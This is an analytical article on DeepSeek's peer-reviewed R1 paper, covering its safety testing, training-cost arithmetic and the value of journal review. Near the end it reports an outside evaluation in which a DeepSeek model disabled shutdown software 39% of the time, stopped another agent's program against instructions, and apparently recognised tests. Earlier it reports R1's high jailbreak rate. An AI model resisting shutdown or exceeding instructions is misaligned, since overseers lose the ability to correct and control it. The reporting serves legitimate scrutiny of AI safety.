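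The evaluation had an openly political purpose. NIST quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and he described the work as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. That is a reason to be careful with its broader claims, but hardly with its jailbreak finding, since DeepSeek had just published a similar one about itself. The American models included the open-weight gpt-oss. If its result was close to the others', an open-weight model can resist these attacks far better than R1 does.

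### Risks the assessment left out

Nearly all of DeepSeek's tests check whether R1 will answer a harmful question, not how much its answer would help. DeepSeek's grading treats an unsafe answer about a weapon the same whether it repeats what is in any encyclopedia or supplies a step that the person asking couldn't have worked out. Evaluators distinguish these cases by testing whether a model has dangerous scientific knowledge, for example about biological and chemical weapons, and whether it gives a novice real assistance. DeepSeek's assessment includes no such test.

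The paper also includes no test of what R1 can do as an agent, a model that uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. A model needs these abilities to carry out cyberattacks or to copy itself to other computers (self-replication). DeepSeek did not test whether R1 would deceive the people overseeing it, either.

METR, an outside organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, had already covered some of this. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, published in March 2025, describes 76 tasks in areas such as cyberattacks, AI research and software engineering. R1 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 35 minutes. For V3, the figure was about 33 minutes, so R1's training in reasoning had made surprisingly little difference. On a separate set of AI research problems, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile when both had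 16 hours.

METR found no significant evidence that R1's autonomous abilities went beyond those of existing models, and rated it roughly level with the best models of September 2024. METR made only a moderate effort to draw out R1's abilities, and warned that better supporting software might reveal greater ones. Still, its results suggest that autonomous action was more a gap in DeepSeek's reporting than a hidden danger in R1. METR did not test for biological or chemical risks.

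The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without releasing the results, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the scope and timing of the evaluation are unknown.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $294,000

The supplement contains everything needed to calculate the training cost. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, measured the work in GPU hours (one chip working for one hour), and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

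| Stage | Calculation | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 chips × 198 hours | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | DeepSeek gives only the total | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 chips × 80 hours | 40,960 | $81,920 |
| Total | | 147,336 | $294,672 |

DeepSeek rounded the hours to 147,000, which gives $294,000. R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. It belongs in the total because DeepSeek used some of its output to train R1. DeepSeek describes the R1 stage as taking "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days are 96 hours, and the extra 16 would add about $16,000.

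The $2 hourly rate matters more than the rounding because it is an assumed price rather than a bill DeepSeek paid. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for chips of this kind, which would put the cost of R1's training between about $220,000 and $440,000.

DeepSeek reported the number of hours itself, but it is plausible. In January 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in computing, estimated from the preprint that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. Epoch had to guess how many answers the model generated at each training step, and warned that this could make its calculation too high by a factor of two. The reported cost is about a third of Epoch's estimate, which isn't suspicious given how much Epoch had to assume.

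The largest omission by far is the cost of the base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU hours for training V3, or $5.576 million at the same $2 an hour. Adding the $294,000 for R1's training brings the total to about $5.87 million, of which R1's share is only 5%. The disclosure is useful because it shows that a company that already has a strong base model can add reasoning to it quite cheaply, but not that a company without one could build R1 for $294,000.

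DeepSeek also left out the trial runs. According to the supplement, it first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on another type of Nvidia chip, the A100. Elsewhere it mentions reinforcement learning on models with 7, 16, 32 and 230 billion parameters. The cost table has no separate line for any of this work or for salaries, which an hourly chip price doesn't cover. Similarly, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data from the V3 figure.

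The omitted costs could easily exceed the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, final runs costing $5.87 million would imply total computing spending of $26 million to $61 million. This is only a rough guide, because the shares cover a year of each company's work rather than the development of a single model.

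Many reports nevertheless presented $294,000 as the price of R1. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that training the model took that sum and 512 chips. Scientific American put $300,000 in its subtitle, though the article explained that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also pointed out that the figure excluded V3.

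ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a new model could eventually cost $100 billion or more. The article mentioned the base model's cost but still concluded that R1 appeared to have "completely shot down" the forecast. Amodei was forecasting the whole cost of much larger future models, whereas DeepSeek's figure covers the last stage of training an existing model.

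People had made much the same mistake in January with the larger number, $6 million. Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Gavin Baker that month, who called it wildly misleading to give that as R1's cost because DeepSeek had excluded its earlier research and experiments. The $6 million was the cost of V3, reported before R1 came out, so it also excluded R1's own training.

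## Whether the paper set a precedent for other companies

The Nature paper included safety scores and a training cost that DeepSeek's January preprint had left out, and researchers who wanted more disclosure from AI companies hoped others would follow its example. Tunstall, one of the reviewers, called it "a very welcome precedent" in Scientific American, and Sun told the magazine that other companies should do the same. But by early December 2026, no leading AI company seems to have published a comparable journal paper on one of its main general-purpose models, and DeepSeek had gone back to releasing its own reports without peer review.

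### The case for journal review

A company that reports on its own model both chooses and runs the tests. According to the South China Morning Post, Nature's editorial board accused AI developers of "marking their own homework" by picking benchmarks that make their models look good, and complained that the developers disclose too little about risks.

DeepSeek's V4, released on 24 April 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. CAISI (2026), the US government center that had earlier tested R1, ran V4 on a set of benchmarks it had fixed in advance. Going by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores:

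| Test | Subject | Did DeepSeek report it for V4? | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | No | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | No | 74% | 72% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | No | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 46% |
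| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 63% |

There is no sign that DeepSeek invented its scores, since CAISI reproduced its result on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek also left out some science and mathematics tests on which V4 beat Opus, so it didn't omit only the tests V4 did badly on. V4 fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the last two of which use non-public questions. It may be worse at those kinds of work, or DeepSeek may have tuned it towards well-known public tests. Either way, someone who read only DeepSeek's benchmark table would probably have overrated the model, although DeepSeek concedes in the same report that V4 trails the leading models in reasoning by three to six months.

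A reviewer can ask for a test that the company would not have chosen, and an editor can insist on an answer. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek told the reviewers how it kept test questions out of R1's training data and how it evaluated the risks.

DeepSeek disclosed much less about V4. The contents list of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no section on safety. The passage on training data describes how DeepSeek removed auto-generated and templated web pages, but doesn't mention removing test questions. In a separate eight-page model card, DeepSeek (2026) gives no safety results either, and describes the pretraining data only as public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties. Some of the report's evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, such as a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers in which 52% said V4 was ready to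 be their main coding model.

One company's papers can't prove that peer review led DeepSeek to publish a safety assessment. DeepSeek may have tested V4's safety and kept the results to itself, as it reportedly did with an earlier evaluation of frontier risks. Still, as supporters of review would expect, the R1 preprint and the V4 report both lack a safety assessment, while the peer-reviewed paper has one.

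Tunstall told Scientific American that outsiders can hardly judge whether a model is dangerous if companies keep most of this process private. Kambhampati similarly said in Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by going through review, so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

Peer review only partly explains why outsiders could judge R1's risks. DeepSeek had published its main algorithm and R1's weights in January, and researchers at METR and Cisco tested the model before Nature published the paper. The details DeepSeek added for the journal are useful, but access to the weights probably helped outsiders more.

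Many of the people who praised the process also had some stake in it. Tunstall and Kambhampati were reviewers, and Nature's editorial, "Bring us your LLMs", invited submissions to the journal.

### Objections and replies

A researcher in AI governance published a detailed critical commentary on the paper in 2026 in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, a journal from Nature's publisher, and summarizes it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The first complaint is that the main text covers the training data in a single sentence, which amounts to saying that it all came from the internet. The supplement gives counts for the mathematics problems and the code, but the researcher found nothing in it about where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it was biased or under copyright. The researcher compares this to a chemistry paper that doesn't name its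 reagents.

The complaint is slightly overstated, because DeepSeek does name some sources, such as programming-contest websites. But it is fair about the pretraining data, which matters most for the disputes over contamination and OpenAI's outputs. The critic wants authors to provide a datasheet, a standard record of how a dataset was put together. An editor could require one for publication, but a company that fears copyright claims might prefer to withdraw, and then the public would get neither the datasheet nor the paper.

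The critic also calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but static, meaning that it can't reveal what malicious users will come up with later. That does limit what a good score shows, since a model that responds safely to every prompt on a fixed list may still give an unsafe answer to a new one. But the static test was enough to expose R1's weakness without its filter, because the model gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of DeepSeek's jailbreaks. The test's limits matter more for the filtered service, where the low rate of unsafe answers might not last once attackers had studied the filter.

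Another complaint is that the paper never discusses who is responsible if R1 produces something harmful. Peer reviewers are poorly placed to settle that, since it is mostly a question for legislators and courts. But it is relevant to R1, because DeepSeek recommends that developers who run the model add their own filter, which leaves open who is to blame when they don't. The commentary proposes independent audits and ethics review by people from several disciplines, both of which would go beyond what journals normally do.

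Timing is a more serious problem, and better reviewing wouldn't solve it. Nature published the paper nearly eight months after DeepSeek released R1, and by then the company had already released an updated version. Late review is a particular problem for an open-weight model, because if reviewers find something dangerous, the company can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

A company could wait for peer review before releasing a model, but few would hold back a commercial product for seven months. Reviewers can more realistically influence the company's next model, or the decisions of businesses that haven't yet adopted the current one. They can influence the next model only if the company keeps up the better practices when it isn't under review, and the V4 report suggests that DeepSeek didn't.

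Reviewers also verify less than people may assume. Sun told Scientific American that rigorous review "certainly helps verify the validity and usefulness of the model," but the reviewers didn't retrain R1. That would have required DeepSeek's training data and roughly $294,000 in chip rental, even starting from V3-Base. The best evidence that the method works comes from other laboratories' attempts to replicate it, which the January preprint had already made possible.

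OpenAI and Google got papers on two closed models, GPT-3 and PaLM, through peer review. A journal could accept such a paper again if it settled for less detail about the method, but the reviewers would then have little to examine besides the company's own scores. If journals insist on more detail, companies that keep their models closed may be unwilling to provide it, which would limit review to companies like DeepSeek that already give away their weights.

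### Who followed DeepSeek

Zhu Xiaohu, a Shanghai-based AI safety researcher, expected many companies to follow DeepSeek's example. He told the South China Morning Post that the paper would become "a template, a prototype", and predicted that it would influence the industry as R1's release had.

R1's training method spread widely, but the way DeepSeek published the model has had much less influence. Sun said in Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. DeepSeek still used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, to train V4.

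The closest thing to a successor came from a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* reports that BAAI published a paper in Nature in February 2026, the second by a Chinese large-model team, after DeepSeek's. BAAI had first described the work in a preprint, *Emu3* (2024). Emu3 is a family of models that handle text, images and video, all trained to predict the next token, as language models are. The Nature paper therefore covers whole models, as DeepSeek's did. But Emu3 was more a scientific test of whether one training method could replace several specialized ones than a rival to the leading chatbots.

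BAAI's Nature paper probably wasn't a response to DeepSeek's example. Its preprint dates from September 2024, before R1 existed and about 16 months before the Nature version. If the review took as long as R1's, BAAI submitted the manuscript around July 2025, two months before the R1 paper came out.

Other papers in Nature and its sister journals use AI models without putting the models themselves under review. Nature's *AIによる科学ソフトウエアの改善* ("Improving scientific software with AI") summarizes a paper about a tool that uses a language model to combine and improve existing algorithms. Reviewers of a paper like this need to know whether the tool produces better software, and have little reason to ask how a company trained the underlying model or whether that model resists jailbreaks.

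People can apply the precedent loosely, as promotional coverage of a medical paper shows. In August 2026, 投资界's *中国数据生成团队，首次登上Nature期刊* (2026) described a Hong Kong start-up as the first Chinese "data-generation" company to publish in a major Nature-family journal. The start-up's paper, in Nature Communications, uses scans and clinical records from 1,621 patients to predict which kidney cancer patients will lose kidney function after surgery, and has nothing to do with reviewing a general-purpose model. The article lists only DeepSeek and ModelBest as Chinese large-model companies that had published in such journals before. If the list is complete, at most one other Chinese large-model company had done so in the eleven months after the R1 paper.

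DeepSeek doesn't seem to have put its later models through peer review. No journal paper has appeared on V3.2, released in 2025, or on V4. It is too early to be sure about V4, because journals keep submissions confidential. The R1 paper came out almost eight months after the model's release, and a V4 paper on the same schedule would come out in late December 2026.

The other companies more likely skipped peer review because they had less to gain than because they lacked time. Nearly fifteen months have passed since the R1 paper, about twice as long as its review took. DeepSeek was a little-known company whose claims many people doubted, and a Nature paper gave it credibility that OpenAI or Google may not feel they need. The other companies would also have had to answer eight specialists' questions in public.

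Some admirers of DeepSeek drew the opposite lesson about journals. Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Global Times (2025) a few weeks after the R1 paper that many important papers no longer appear in the traditional authoritative journals. He saw DeepSeek as a tipping point for research based on openly shared resources. AI companies have behaved more as Wang described than as Zhu predicted.

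In an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, praised China's open-source AI as "frugal and sustainability-friendly" and mentioned that the original DeepSeek model had appeared in Nature (*AI不一定越贵越好！《自然》主编谈中国开源路径*, November 2026).

### Journal review and the alternatives

In 2026 the public learned about new models mainly from company reports, outside evaluators and government testers. The table compares these sources with journal review, using DeepSeek's models as examples.

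| Form of scrutiny | Who chooses the questions? | What can the testers use? | Does it come before release? | Can the public read the exchange with the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal review (R1) | The company at first, then the reviewers | The manuscript, the supplement and R1's public weights | No, the paper came out almost eight months later | Yes, in full |
| System card or technical report (V4) | The company | Everything, if they are the company's own staff | The testing can, and the document usually appears at about the time of release | No, and there may be no exchange |
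| Outside evaluator (Fangcun, on V4.1 Flash) | The evaluator | The same online access as any customer | No, but the results were out within eleven days | No |
| Government testing (CAISI, on V4) | The government, with some secret questions | The downloadable weights | No, the results came out a week later | No |

A company can test its own model while there is still time to delay or change it, which is a large advantage. The weakness is that nobody outside can make the company run an awkward test or publish a bad result. Companies sometimes invite outsiders in before release, but the company decides what they may see.

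Government testers can work quickly when the weights are public. CAISI ran V4 on rented chips and published its findings on 1 May 2026, seven days after the release. Secret questions protect against contamination better than any filter a company applies to its own data. But outsiders can't inspect the questions, so readers have to trust CAISI about PortBench much as they have to trust DeepSeek about its training data. CAISI says it will publish a fuller description. Its V4 report covers only capabilities and cost, so it doesn't provide the safety assessment that DeepSeek left out.

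An outside evaluator has tested a later DeepSeek model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun tested the model as an agent to see whether it would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. DeepSeek's safety assessment of R1 did not test that model as an agent.

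V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models on several of these tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its findings more independent but also limits them. A customer's access is enough to observe how a model behaves, but not to learn what in its training caused that behavior. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it might act differently in ordinary use.

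DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the findings, and it had no obligation to. A journal editor could have refused to publish until DeepSeek explained the 39%. But the explanation might have taken months to appear, and AsiaOne reports that the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in the week after its release.
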